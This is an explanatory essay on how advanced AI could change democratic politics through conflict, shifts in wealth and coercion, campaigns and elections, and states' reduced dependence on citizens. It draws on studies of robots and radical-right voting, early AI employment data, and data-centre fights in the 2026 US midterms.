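# How advanced AI could reshape democratic politics: conflict, power, the democratic process, and the state's dependence on citizens

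## The four channels and the terms they need

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks people need thought to do, such as drafting a letter, planning a route or recognising a face. Research on its political effects grew quickly after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The broadest survey of that research comes from a task force of the American Political Science Association. The task force released draft chapters in May 2026, ahead of the printed book, because the subject was moving so fast, according to its co-chair, Nathaniel Persily, in Stanford Law School's *How Will AI Reshape Politics?* (2026). Persily and Tucker (2026) brought together close to 60 scholars for the report, *Artificial Intelligence, Politics, and Political Science*. The book version, American Political Science Association (2027), is due in January. Its central argument is that AI's political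 impact depends on regulation, institutions and political choices as well as on what the technology can do.

Advanced AI could affect democratic politics through four channels. It gives people new things to fight over, shifts wealth and the means of coercion, changes how campaigns, elections and public debate work, and may leave states less dependent on their citizens.

### AGI and liberal democracy

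Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which does not exist yet. AGI is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, at least as well as they do it. Definitions differ on whose performance it must match. *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (Lazar and Pascal, 2024) uses the median human. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) requires the system to do at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a broad range of mental work, a standard taken from researchers at Google DeepMind. The difference matters for politics because a system only as good as the median person could take over a great deal of clerical work and cost people their wages, but a government could not use it to replace its best lawyers and tax inspectors.

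In late 2026, the strongest AI systems work as agents. People give them a goal, and they carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, often finishing software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. More than a billion people use AI. No system yet does nearly all cognitive work, so AGI is still in the future.

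Even a machine that met the definition would not change politics immediately. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that tried out a model for detecting fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms it flagged did not exist, but the department still acted slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up.

Liberal democracy is government chosen by citizens in free and fair elections and limited by law, courts and individual rights. A country that held honest elections but recorded every conversation its citizens had would be a democracy of some kind, but hardly a liberal one. Democratic resilience is a democracy's ability to withstand pressure and recover without losing free elections or the rule of law.

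### How each channel works

Conflict is the first channel because it requires the least from the technology. AI helps some groups and hurts others, the groups make demands, and parties take up those demands. If the division lasts and parties organise around it, it becomes a political cleavage, like the old one between workers and owners. Who will be on each side of a division over AI is an open question. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of AI and work in 33 parliaments, draws on survey research that suggests politics starts before machines displace workers, and not only afterwards with arguments about compensation, as one common view holds. Citizens also have views on the technology itself. Some want to slow it down or protect existing jobs, while others want digitalisation to go faster.

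Such a fight can begin before any damage occurs, as it has with taxation. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) describes several proposals from 2026 to tax AI use, prompted by the worry that public revenue will fall as fewer workers pay tax. The technology entrepreneur Palmer Luckey objects that such a tax would mostly make foreign models more attractive. He also objects that collecting it would require a system for monitoring how people use AI, which has made surveillance part of the dispute.

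The power channel concerns who owns wealth and who can coerce. When software replaces a worker, the money that paid the wage can go to the owners of the software and the computers. The labour share, the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits, then falls, and the capital share rises. Coercion changes too, because AI can do surveillance that used to require people. Bullock and colleagues give the example of street cameras. Today an officer typically goes through the footage after someone has reported a crime, whereas an AI model could analyse every feed all the time. Once monitoring costs so little, they expect governments to do more of it and to punish smaller offences. They illustrate this with a 2022 recall of Tesla's driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. People do this constantly and are rarely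 punished, but the regulator could see all of the software's rolling stops and treated them as a defect.

AI could change the democratic process by making language much cheaper to produce. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) points out that campaigning, lawmaking and public debate all rely on language, and that AI produces text, voices and images at almost no cost. The most discussed threat to election integrity is the deepfake, which is AI-made audio, images or video showing a person saying or doing something they did not. Mass challenges to voter registrations may be a more telling example. Activists in the United States have used a tool called EagleAI to search for supposedly fraudulent registrations and challenge them in bulk, often on thin evidence, and at least one county in Georgia approved it for maintaining the electoral roll.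 Filing a challenge with such a tool takes almost no effort, but an official still has to check each one. Someone who files thousands just before the review deadline can leave officials no time to correct the errors.

The last channel is the state's dependence on its citizens. Citizen leverage is anything a government needs that its citizens can withhold, such as work, taxes, military service, obedience and votes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that AI could replace citizens' contributions to tax revenue, the security apparatus and the legal system. A government whose income came from the profits of a few data centres would have less reason to pay for schools, since that income would not depend on skilled workers. Historians have linked the spread of the franchise, the legal right to vote, to governments' need for workers and soldiers. Rentier states, which rely mainly on income such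 as oil revenue, offer a partial preview of how citizens' political power could shrink if governments needed them less.

This argument about incentives is incomplete, because a government that fears losing the next election has a reason to please voters even if it needs nothing else from them. The channel can do serious harm only if the other three also weaken the vote.

### How the channels act on one another

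When a firm replaces a clerk with an AI service, the state loses the clerk's income tax and social contributions, and part of the former wage goes to the company that owns the model. If that company is abroad, the state may lose that money too, which is why *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* gives the foreign-owned share of AI's intellectual property such a large role in its model economy. If the company is domestic and pays tax, the state may collect as much revenue as before, but it now depends on a handful of firms instead of millions of earners. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing the units of text that AI models process, concludes that a state funded by AI capital loses its incentive to look after citizens. It therefore recommends passing the tax early, while governments still have a reason to do so.

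The two outcomes differ more than the literature tends to suggest. A state that cannot tax foreign profits becomes poor and may need its remaining taxpayers more than ever. It becomes independent of its people only if it can tax those profits. Taxing AI therefore protects citizens' incomes but may also weaken their influence over the government, unless the law also sets who controls the revenue and what they spend it on.

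Meanwhile the owners of AI have more to spend on politics. US law already lets them use super PACs, campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't give money to candidates or coordinate spending with them. AI could make their political spending more effective. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) considers a world in which some people have much better AI agents than others, and finds that the agents could amplify elite influence. With broad access, the same agents could run campaigns for grassroots groups that cannot afford staff. If well-funded persuasion defeats a tax on AI profits, the owners can spend those profits on the next campaign. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, describes a similar interaction in an interview for which Qureshi published notes. She thinks that growing inequality and a declining public ability to understand events could be just as dangerous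 as deliberate seizures of power such as military coups, which are what many people who worry about concentrated power have in mind.

Job loss can also strain democratic resilience directly. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* cites German unemployment of just over 30% in 1933, the year Hitler took power. The precedent is fairly weak, because the United States also had mass unemployment in those years and kept its elections. Unemployment strained both countries, but other factors decided whether their democratic institutions survived.

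The conflict channel can counteract the other three. Frightened workers who still have jobs, unions and votes can demand taxes, limits on surveillance or a share in the ownership of AI. Whether they succeed depends largely on whether they act before their leverage declines.

### What is visible now and what needs AGI

AI and jobs are already a political issue, although mass unemployment has not occurred. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has warned that within five years AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and that unemployment could reach 10 to 20%. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* cites this forecast alongside AI companies' own proposals for shorter working weeks and public wealth funds. The task force chapter *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) shows that current models differ widely on which occupations are vulnerable.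 It suggests this may be why public opinion is unsettled, with many people fearing for their own jobs while a majority seems optimistic about AI overall. The chapter also finds that the cost of training and running AI has already increased the concentration of capital. A collapse of the labour share would require something close to AGI, and a police force with hardly any people in it would require robots as well.

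Campaigns already use AI every day. *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2026), another task force chapter, examines whether AI can replace the human, assist the human or do neither in each political task. In campaigning, AI speeds up the production of material and has shown greater persuasive power than traditional methods. Election offices have adopted it far less and, because it tends to invent facts, use it only for back-office work.

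In a survey of Californians in summer 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that only 8% felt very confident that they could tell real from fake content online, and that 57% were very concerned about the influence of deepfakes and other AI-made content on elections. These figures cannot show whether fakes changed anyone's vote. Summerfield and colleagues looked at fakes in the elections of early 2024 and found little evidence that any had changed a result.

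AGI could change the democratic process in a way that no election office could detect. Lazar and Pascal argue that if AGI were better than most people at all cognitive tasks, it would very likely be better at governing too. Officials would let it carry out rules, then write them, and eventually choose which problems deserve attention, all without anyone seizing power. Lazar and Pascal doubt that human supervision would be an adequate safeguard because, in their view, decades of experience with automation suggest that people who are supposed to step in at the critical moment usually fail to.

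Of the four channels, the state's dependence on its citizens has the least direct evidence, because most governments still rely heavily on citizens for revenue. For now, tests of this channel have to draw on history or on states with unusual sources of income.

### Two other ways to divide the subject

Summerfield and colleagues sort the effects of AI by the part of democracy they affect. Epistemic effects concern citizens' ability to make informed choices. Material effects concern the mechanisms of democracy, such as voter rolls and the drafting of laws. In November 2023, for example, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed a law that a language model had written. Foundational effects concern principles such as equality and accountability. *The Impact of Advanced AI Systems on Democracy*, the version of their paper published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, uses the same scheme.

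Their division has two strengths that the four channels lack. It pairs every danger with a possible benefit. For example, a model can flood voters with propaganda, but it can also check facts or help opponents find common ground. The division also covers the question of who is to blame. An airline whose chatbot had given a customer wrong advice tried to treat the chatbot as a legal entity responsible for its own decisions, and a minister could try the same. Citizens might then not know whom to vote out, even if they kept their jobs, their privacy and honest elections. But the division hardly covers AI as an issue that parties compete over, or the state's need for its people.

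Bullock and colleagues begin from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who hold that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are about equally strong. A state that is too strong becomes a despotic Leviathan that suppresses its people, while one that is too weak is an absent Leviathan, unable to keep order or protect rights. Both sides constantly try to gain power, and new technology can shift the balance either way. AGI in government hands would make society easier to understand and control. AGI in private hands could create false identities and financial structures too intricate for any inspector to follow, and billions of agents acting for their users could overwhelm regulators.

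The four channels leave out the weak state, since most of the fears they collect are about rulers and owners with too much power. Danielle Allen and Glen Weyl, whose article the Journal of Democracy summarises, also name two perils, but theirs are the collapse of democratic control over key state functions and the concentration of power in a few hands. The corridor argument also applies within the bureaucracy. Automated audits at the US tax agency fall heavily on poor families who claim a tax credit for low earners, partly because their returns are simple enough for a crude program to process. Bullock and colleagues think more capable AI could judge those cases in context and take on the complicated returns of the rich.

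However, the corridor is hard to test as a forecast because both greater control and greater disorder fit it. In this account, the direction depends largely on whether governments or private groups gain the capability sooner. The claims about the four channels are narrower, and real cases can count against them.

For conflict, those cases are the votes of workers exposed to industrial robots and the 2026 US midterm elections. Three cases test the claims about power: the distribution of AI income, face recognition in China, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The distribution of AI income also matters for the tax base, and therefore for citizen leverage. Three more test the claims about the democratic process: experiments with persuasive chatbots, AI-made fakes and wrong answers in elections since 2024, and public consultations that receive machine-written comments. The evidence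 on the state's dependence on its citizens comes from the extension of the vote and from oil states.

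## Job loss and votes: industrial robots as a precedent for AI

Industrial robots are the closest precedent for the conflict that AI may cause over jobs. From the mid-1990s, factories in Europe and the United States installed many robots that can weld, assemble and pack without an operator. Some regions got many more than others, so economists can compare how the regions voted.

### Robots and the radical right in western Europe

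Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were the Robots*, studied 83 parliamentary elections in 14 western European countries between 1993 and 2016. The available robot counts cover countries and industries but not regions, so they estimated each region's exposure from the jobs it had before the robots came:

regional exposure = the sum, over all manufacturing industries, of (the industry's share of the region's workers before the robots came) × (new robots in that industry nationwide, per worker it employed before they came)

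Suppose carmakers add ten robots per 1,000 workers and food companies add one. A region with 20% of its workers in carmaking and 10% in food scores 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.1. A region with those shares reversed scores 1.2. The score uses old employment figures because robots later change who works where.

Comparing these scores with votes could still mislead. Firms buy more robots in good times, when voters may also be more likely to support mainstream parties, which would hide part of the effect. Strong unions might influence both robot purchases and votes. Economists handle such problems with an instrument, something that affects robot adoption but has no other link to local politics. Here the instrument is robot adoption by the same industry in the other countries. If carmakers across Europe automate at once, the likely cause is better or cheaper robots, not local politics in one Italian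 region. The estimate then uses only the part of Italian adoption that adoption in the other countries predicts.

Radical-right parties won 1.8 percentage points more of the vote in regions where exposure was one standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) higher. This is a large effect, since those parties averaged only 5.7% of the vote. The estimate is about half as big without the instrument.

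A person's current job is a poor guide to their exposure to robots. A car worker who lost his job to a robot and now cleans a fast-food restaurant does work that robots hardly threaten. Anelli and colleagues wanted to count people like him as exposed, so they estimated the probability that each person would have held each job in the early 1990s, given their age, sex, education and region. They multiplied each probability by a score for how easily machines could do the job, added up the results, and multiplied the total by the national growth in robots. Among nearly 100,000 survey respondents, one standard deviation more exposure raised the probability of a radical-right vote by 2.8 percentage points. The increase was 1.3 points when the scores came from workers' own expectations about technology instead of expert estimates.

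The link could arise because education and age affect votes for reasons unrelated to robots. When the researchers compared people of the same social class with similar values, the effect shrank by about a quarter. An instrument based on foreign robots could also be biased if another shock, such as Chinese imports, hit the same industries in every country. The published version, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021), still finds the link after accounting for globalisation, hostility to immigrants and fear of losing status.

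### Did robots elect Donald Trump?

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, applied much the same measure to 722 American commuting zones, areas where most people live and work. They compared robot adoption between 2011 and 2015 with the change in the Republican vote from 2012 to 2016. They treated Trump as the candidate of voters who wanted radical change, although he barely mentioned technology in his campaign.

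The Republican share rose by 1.3 points more in a county with high robot exposure (the 75th percentile) than in one with low exposure (the 25th). Just over a quarter of that link remains after controlling for demographics, manufacturing, Chinese imports and differences between states. The preferred estimate is higher, at 1.3 points for each additional robot per 1,000 workers. It uses an instrument based on each area's mix of industries in 1980 instead of its recent mix, which removes recent local shocks but still relies on American robot purchases. An instrument based on European robots would be closer to the test in the European study, but it predicts American exposure very weakly once all the controls are included, and the resulting estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

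The paper is best known for estimating that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and with them the presidency, if robot exposure had grown 95% less. But she wins Pennsylvania by only about a hundredth of a percentage point in that calculation, or several hundred votes out of six million, and without Pennsylvania she loses the election. Under the smaller estimate, which uses no instrumental variable, she gains only Michigan. Robots probably helped Trump in places that had many of them, but I would not put much weight on the claim that they decided the election.

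### From a lost job to a vote

Exposure to robots moved votes to the protectionist right and away from both the pro-trade left and the liberal right, while the protectionist left gained nothing measurable. Lost income is the simplest explanation, but poorer voters would be expected to turn to the left, which promises redistribution. Anelli and colleagues did find that more exposed people were less likely to have a permanent contract, more likely to find their household income insufficient, and less satisfied with their government and with democracy.

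Piero Stanig suggests in PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds* that one reason may be the decline of trade unions, which used to connect factory workers with left-wing parties. Anelli and his coauthors later examined union membership in 15 countries between 2002 and 2018. They found that union density fell in exposed regions because jobs moved from unionised industries to less unionised ones. Robots therefore seem to weaken unions, but this doesn't establish that weaker unions moved voters to the right.

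Lost status could explain why welfare payments have done little to calm voters. A machinist who ends up in a warehouse may keep much of his income with the help of benefits and still feel that he has lost status. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. A fifth of workers said they would stay in their job even if offered a guaranteed income worth 120% of their pay, and this share was about the same among rich and poor. But the workers who valued their job mainly for its status would leave for the smallest guaranteed income, typically 60% of their pay. Many of them planned to start a business or look for another job, options that a machinist in a declining town may not have.

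*Misattributed blame* argues that people whose jobs are at risk from automation often blame globalisation instead, and so demand policies that do little for them. Politicians have a reason to go along with this. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) find that economic nationalists agree on limiting imports but disagree about limiting automation, so a campaign against imports keeps them united. People can also blame immigrants. In an experiment that Anelli and colleagues cite, participants chose to lay off more immigrants when the layoffs were due to automation than when they were due to a general restructuring.

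### Telling people about the threat

Correcting voters' beliefs about what causes job losses may not change their demands. In three experiments by the political scientist Baobao Zhang, making people more aware of automation neither reduced their opposition to globalisation nor increased their support for policies to prepare workers, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019).

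Other experiments found small or contradictory effects. *Technology Threats to Employment, Issues, and Candidate and Party Preferences* (2022) reports an experiment in which Americans learned how much technology threatened their own jobs. Republicans became slightly more supportive of Republican candidates whether their risk was high or low, which is hard to explain by self-interest. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans research findings on automation. The findings reduced their worries and moved their policy demands in opposite directions depending on their prior beliefs. The average effect can therefore be close to zero even when many people have changed their minds.

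Experience with AI may affect political attitudes differently from information about it. In *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia had British adults use generative AI. Participants felt no more at risk and liked the technology better, but they became more supportive of progressive social policy. In a 2025 experiment by Anelli and others, workers watched a video of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The video affected their support for automation taxes and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

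Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) describe that experiment in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* and ran a much larger one of their own. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Two-thirds expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. Some respondents then read a fictitious politician's statement about automation and AI that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced.

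The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points but did not increase willingness to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign by about three points. Around 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. Two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians had good reason to avoid the subject. Their survey predates the 2026 US midterms, in which AI was a prominent issue.

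These weak results don't contradict the robot studies, because reading three paragraphs on a screen is very different from watching the good jobs in a town disappear over ten years. The experiments suggest that warnings alone rarely mobilise people, but they didn't test the effect of actual job losses.

### AI and employment in 2026

AI threatens different workers from those robots replaced. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares seven sets of predictions about which occupations AI will affect. The predictions differ markedly, but those from 2021 onwards show lower exposure to AI in physical jobs and higher exposure in investigative, artistic and entrepreneurial ones.

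The most discussed evidence of actual job losses comes from the payroll records of millions of American workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, find no widespread job loss through June 2026. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as it did for people of the same age in less exposed jobs. Older, experienced workers have not fallen behind like this. In November 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gap for young workers at 16%.

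The 19% is the gap between more and less exposed occupations, not the share of jobs lost. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that since November 2022, young people's employment has fallen by 11% in the more exposed occupations and grown by 10% in the less exposed ones, so nearly half the gap comes from growth in the less exposed group. The losses occurred where firms use AI to automate work, not where they use it to help people work.

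Researchers still dispute whether AI caused these labor market changes. Chandar (2026) labels the results in *AI and Labor Market Trends* "Correlations, not causal". The main rival explanation is remote work, because the jobs that AI can do are often jobs that people can do from home. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) reports Lambert and Schindler's finding that the effect of AI on hiring shrinks sharply, often to nothing, once the analysis also accounts for remote work. But the 2025 version of the paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same pattern after excluding technology firms and jobs that people can do remotely.

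Unemployment figures show little sign of a crisis. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in unemployment among new American graduates in June to August 2026, when they enter the labour market, compared with earlier summers. Their unemployment had not risen significantly relative to older graduates or young workers without degrees either. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking did not change the result. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that new graduates have a higher unemployment rate than workers as a whole, but economists are unsure that AI is the reason. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites a study of 110 economies in which job advertisements for occupations exposed to AI fell relative to others after ChatGPT's release.

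The payroll and unemployment findings can both be right. If a graduate who wanted to be a programmer works in a shop instead, employment in an exposed occupation is lower but unemployment is no higher. As with the car worker who became a cleaner, a political study that counted only unemployed graduates would miss her.

### Would office workers react as factory workers did?

So far there is no clear sign of it. Jacobs found no significant link between expecting AI to take one's job and intending to vote for a right-wing or populist party. People who expected to be replaced tended to be less pessimistic about AI's effect on politics, apparently because many thought AI would be good for jobs in their industry. People who expected AI to damage their industry were more pessimistic. In Britain, they were also more likely to think the political and economic system was rigged, and some groups among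 them wanted more redistribution. The survey does not show which attitude came first, and it measures expectations, whereas the robot studies estimate exposure from actual robot adoption.

Education is another reason to expect a different reaction. Graduates in the same survey were considerably less likely to support right-wing or populist parties. In the United States, graduates also vote more than non-graduates. Many graduates, including doctors and lawyers, belong to professional bodies that can lobby or restrict who may do certain work, but others, such as junior data analysts, have no licence to protect their jobs.

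Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, points out that the workers exposed to AI are disproportionately young, urban and Democratic. He expects Democrats to campaign against AI on jobs, while Republicans can present the change as a shift of work from city offices to the building trades. Where each district elects one winner, urban graduates may also have less influence than the same number of voters in competitive districts, because many live in places that Democrats win anyway. Robots, by contrast, affected factory workers in Michigan, where a fraction of a percentage point decided the result.

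### Are displaced graduates more dangerous?

Some people expect displaced graduates to destabilise politics more than displaced factory workers did. They draw on Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models. He uses the term "elite overproduction" for when a society trains more people for high positions than it has positions. People who miss out have education, contacts and high expectations, and some of them become leaders of wider discontent that would otherwise be unorganised. AI could produce the same surplus by removing the positions after people have trained for them.

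Tunisia fits the argument fairly well. Before the 2011 uprising that overthrew its dictator, graduates had a higher unemployment rate than less educated workers. In Spain, which had elections, youth unemployment passed 50% after the financial crisis, and young graduates were prominent in the mass protests of 2011. Many of them later supported Podemos, a new left-wing party that entered government in 2020. They changed the party system without bringing down democracy, and they moved left, unlike the workers in the robot studies, who moved right.

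Critics of Turchin also object that "elite" is so loosely defined that a historian can find a surplus of elites before almost any crisis. The number of good positions also isn't fixed. As *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* notes, employment in an exposed field can grow if cheaper work attracts enough new customers. The skills that make graduates effective rebels also help them lobby, litigate and found parties, which is usually easier and safer than rebelling. Turchin's argument is most convincing for countries where graduates don't have those options. In a working democracy, displaced graduates seem more likely to change what parties offer than to overthrow the system.

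AGI would weaken the comparison with robots much further. Anelli and colleagues cite research finding that in Germany, new jobs, mostly in business services, made up for the manufacturing jobs that robots eliminated. Much of the work in business services is office work that AI can now do. If AGI took over nearly all cognitive work, displaced office workers would have to compete for manual jobs, and graduates and factory workers could want the same protection. The robot studies measured how a minority who lost out shifted elections by a few points, so they are little guide to an election in which most voters have lost their work or expect to.

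## AI as an issue in the 2026 US midterm elections

AI became a prominent issue in the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, before it had caused widespread job losses. Americans elected the whole House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and many state governors, and Democrats won both houses of Congress. Candidates argued about AI's effect on jobs, but the AI issue they argued about most was data centers.

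### What candidates fought over

AI models run in data centres, warehouses full of computers, the largest of which can use as much electricity as a city. To supply one, a utility may have to build power stations and lines, and if it spreads the cost over all its customers, household bills rise. This gave people who had never thought much about AI a reason to care about it. Betz (2026) lists energy bills, land use and local control among voters' concerns in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*.

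In Texas, Democrats also campaigned on the public money that data centres receive. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat, wanted to end the state's sales-tax exemption for data centres, which by one projection costs nearly $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship, called for a moratorium on data centres until the legislature could pass restrictions. An organiser in El Paso thought rural voters had connected data-centre subsidies with the closing of their schools (quoted in Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Democrats who took hard-line positions on data centres also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

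The message spread well beyond those states. Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and governors' races, according to an analysis cited by the news site Semafor, whose report is quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). The Democrat Annie Andrews, who won in South Carolina, called Senator Darline Graham "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about the president's data centres than about living costs.

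Both parties' campaigns addressed job losses and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). The main dispute over regulation was whether a federal law should override state laws, which is known as preemption. Many AI companies and investors want one national set of rules. Their opponents fear that Congress would cancel the states' protections and put little in their place.

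### Divisions within the parties

Before the election, Newsweek rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster) on five topics. The average Republican and the average Democrat were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but far apart on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97 (Newsweek, *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms*, 2026).

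Similar averages can hide sharp disagreements inside each party. In Florida, the Republican candidate for governor, Byron Donalds, proposed federal legislation to regulate data centres and supported a state "AI bill of rights" that had failed to pass. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that Public First, a campaign network that wants stronger AI safeguards, ran ads for him that cited his apparent opposition to preemption. Public First's rival, Leading the Future, wants preemption but also funded a group supporting Donalds, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Trump was perhaps the only national politician to praise data centres. Two days after the election, his former press secretary, Sean Spicer, urged Republicans to write Trump's AI accord into law so that they could win the issue by 2028 (*Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, 2026).

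Democrats mostly agreed about data centres but not about the AI industry. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) distinguishes people who want binding rules because advanced AI could be catastrophic from "AI populists", who object mainly to who controls it. The populists want to make the industry's campaign money so unpopular that candidates fear its support. Leading the Future nevertheless had an arm that supported Democrats, and one populist group campaigned against a sitting Democrat, Jimmy Gomez of California.

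Voters were less divided over data centres than their representatives were. Most people who opposed having one in their community voted Democratic, but most Republicans also opposed having one nearby and still voted Republican, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

### Local votes on data centres

On the same day, 41 local measures to restrict data centres were on the ballot in ten states, almost half of them in Ohio. Some banned data centres, and others paused construction or tightened zoning rules. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. Perry, Ohio, put financial and operating conditions on companies seeking tax breaks.

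Voters went against the industry on 40 of the 41 data center measures, with the only exception in Harwood, North Dakota. Early reports gave other figures, mainly because officials were still counting. Times Republican's *Voters across the country reject data centers* (2026) listed 33 measures as passed or leading late on election night, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reported two industry wins the next day. Teale's *Voters reject data centers in local ballot initiatives* (2026) counted one industry win.

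These towns are not a representative sample of the country, since a town is much more likely to hold such a vote if somebody wants to build there and residents have organised against it. But the result is consistent with a national Gallup survey in May, in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

The ballot measures also help explain why people mobilised over AI in 2026 but not in Battiston and colleagues' experiment two years earlier. Opponents of a data centre had a particular site to defend and a local decision to influence, and a "yes" vote could stop construction. Opposing a data centre is different from opposing AI, however, since people who use chatbots every day can also vote against building one.

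The Netherlands had a similar dispute before ChatGPT existed. In December 2021 the council of the small town of Zeewolde approved a very large data centre for Meta. A local party that opposed the project came first in the municipal election three months later, and Meta abandoned the plan that summer. National politicians had also objected by then, so the local election was not the only cause. The case suggests that much of the anger in 2026 would have arisen over any industry that needed as much land and power.

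### Did AI decide votes?

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But in an October NBC poll, only 3% named AI data centres as the country's most important issue. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

These findings are compatible because respondents had to choose one issue in the October poll but could call several issues major in the exit poll. A voter who dislikes Trump, worries about prices and opposes the data centre planned near her home could truthfully call all three major factors, even if she would have voted Democratic without the data centre. An issue changes a result only if it changes whom people vote for or whether they vote.

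However, the 3% probably understates how much data centres mattered. As Reason points out, voters' main worry about data centres was electricity prices, and more voters named the cost of living as their top concern than any other issue. Some of those voters may have been thinking partly of data centres.

Evidence from the campaigns is mixed. *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that an exit poll commissioned by Climate Power, an environmental campaign group, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters. The poll measured which party voters preferred on the issue, not how many votes the issue changed. Operatives from both parties told the *New York Post* that messages against data centres were performing poorly, and Democrats who emphasised them in advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who did not.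 Reason suggests that the message lost its value once Republicans opposed data centres too. Democrats may also have used it more in difficult districts, which would make it look ineffective even if it helped.

Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost when Newsweek published its analysis, 13 had records that it rated as favourable to AI. Showing that voters punished them for those records would require a comparison with the Republicans who won. If most of the winners had similar records, AI made little difference.

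### Could AI become a political cleavage?

Most voters were on the same side of the AI issue in 2026, whereas a cleavage needs voters on both sides. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), an AP-NORC poll published in October, found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% thought development was too slow. Political scientists call a goal that nearly everyone shares a valence issue. Parties compete over who can be trusted to deliver it, as they do with low crime. Democrats had the advantage in that competition in 2026, but Republicans could adopt the same position by 2028.

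AI would look more like a cleavage if the parties moved apart on it instead. One party might promise to limit AI and protect existing jobs, while the other promised faster growth and cheaper services. Unions and business groups would then each have a reason to ally permanently with one party, and voters who disagreed with their own party about AI might leave it.

The best evidence on whether AI is becoming a cleavage would come from interviewing the same people in 2026 and 2028. If it is, their opinions of AI in 2026 should predict who changes party by 2028, even among people with the same views on prices and the president. The division should also appear in places with no data centre nearby, and workers whose jobs AI threatens should vote differently from similar workers whose jobs are safer, as people exposed to robots did in Europe. Trump cannot run again, so the 2028 election will also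 show whether the division depends on him. If voters lose interest in AI once electricity bills stop rising, their concern was mostly about the bills.

### The groups that spent the money

Leading the Future started in August 2025. Its largest donors were the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, their firm, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. It worked through two main super PACs, Think Big, which supported Democrats, and American Mission, which supported Republicans. A separate conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, also supported Republicans who favoured AI.

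The Public First network began a few months later to oppose it. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network. Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be used on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). But the nonprofit passed more than $24 million to three super PACs, according to filings examined in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). US law does not require such nonprofits to name their donors, so the public cannot easily check whose money paid for what.

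Two smaller groups attacked candidates they saw as friendly to the AI industry. Guardrails Alliance, founded by Democratic organisers in June 2026, drew support from technology workers and teachers' unions. It had less than $400,000 in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). It later spent $612,000 against one Republican in North Carolina. Rob Flaherty, who had worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, helped lead the other group, Tomorrow Together.

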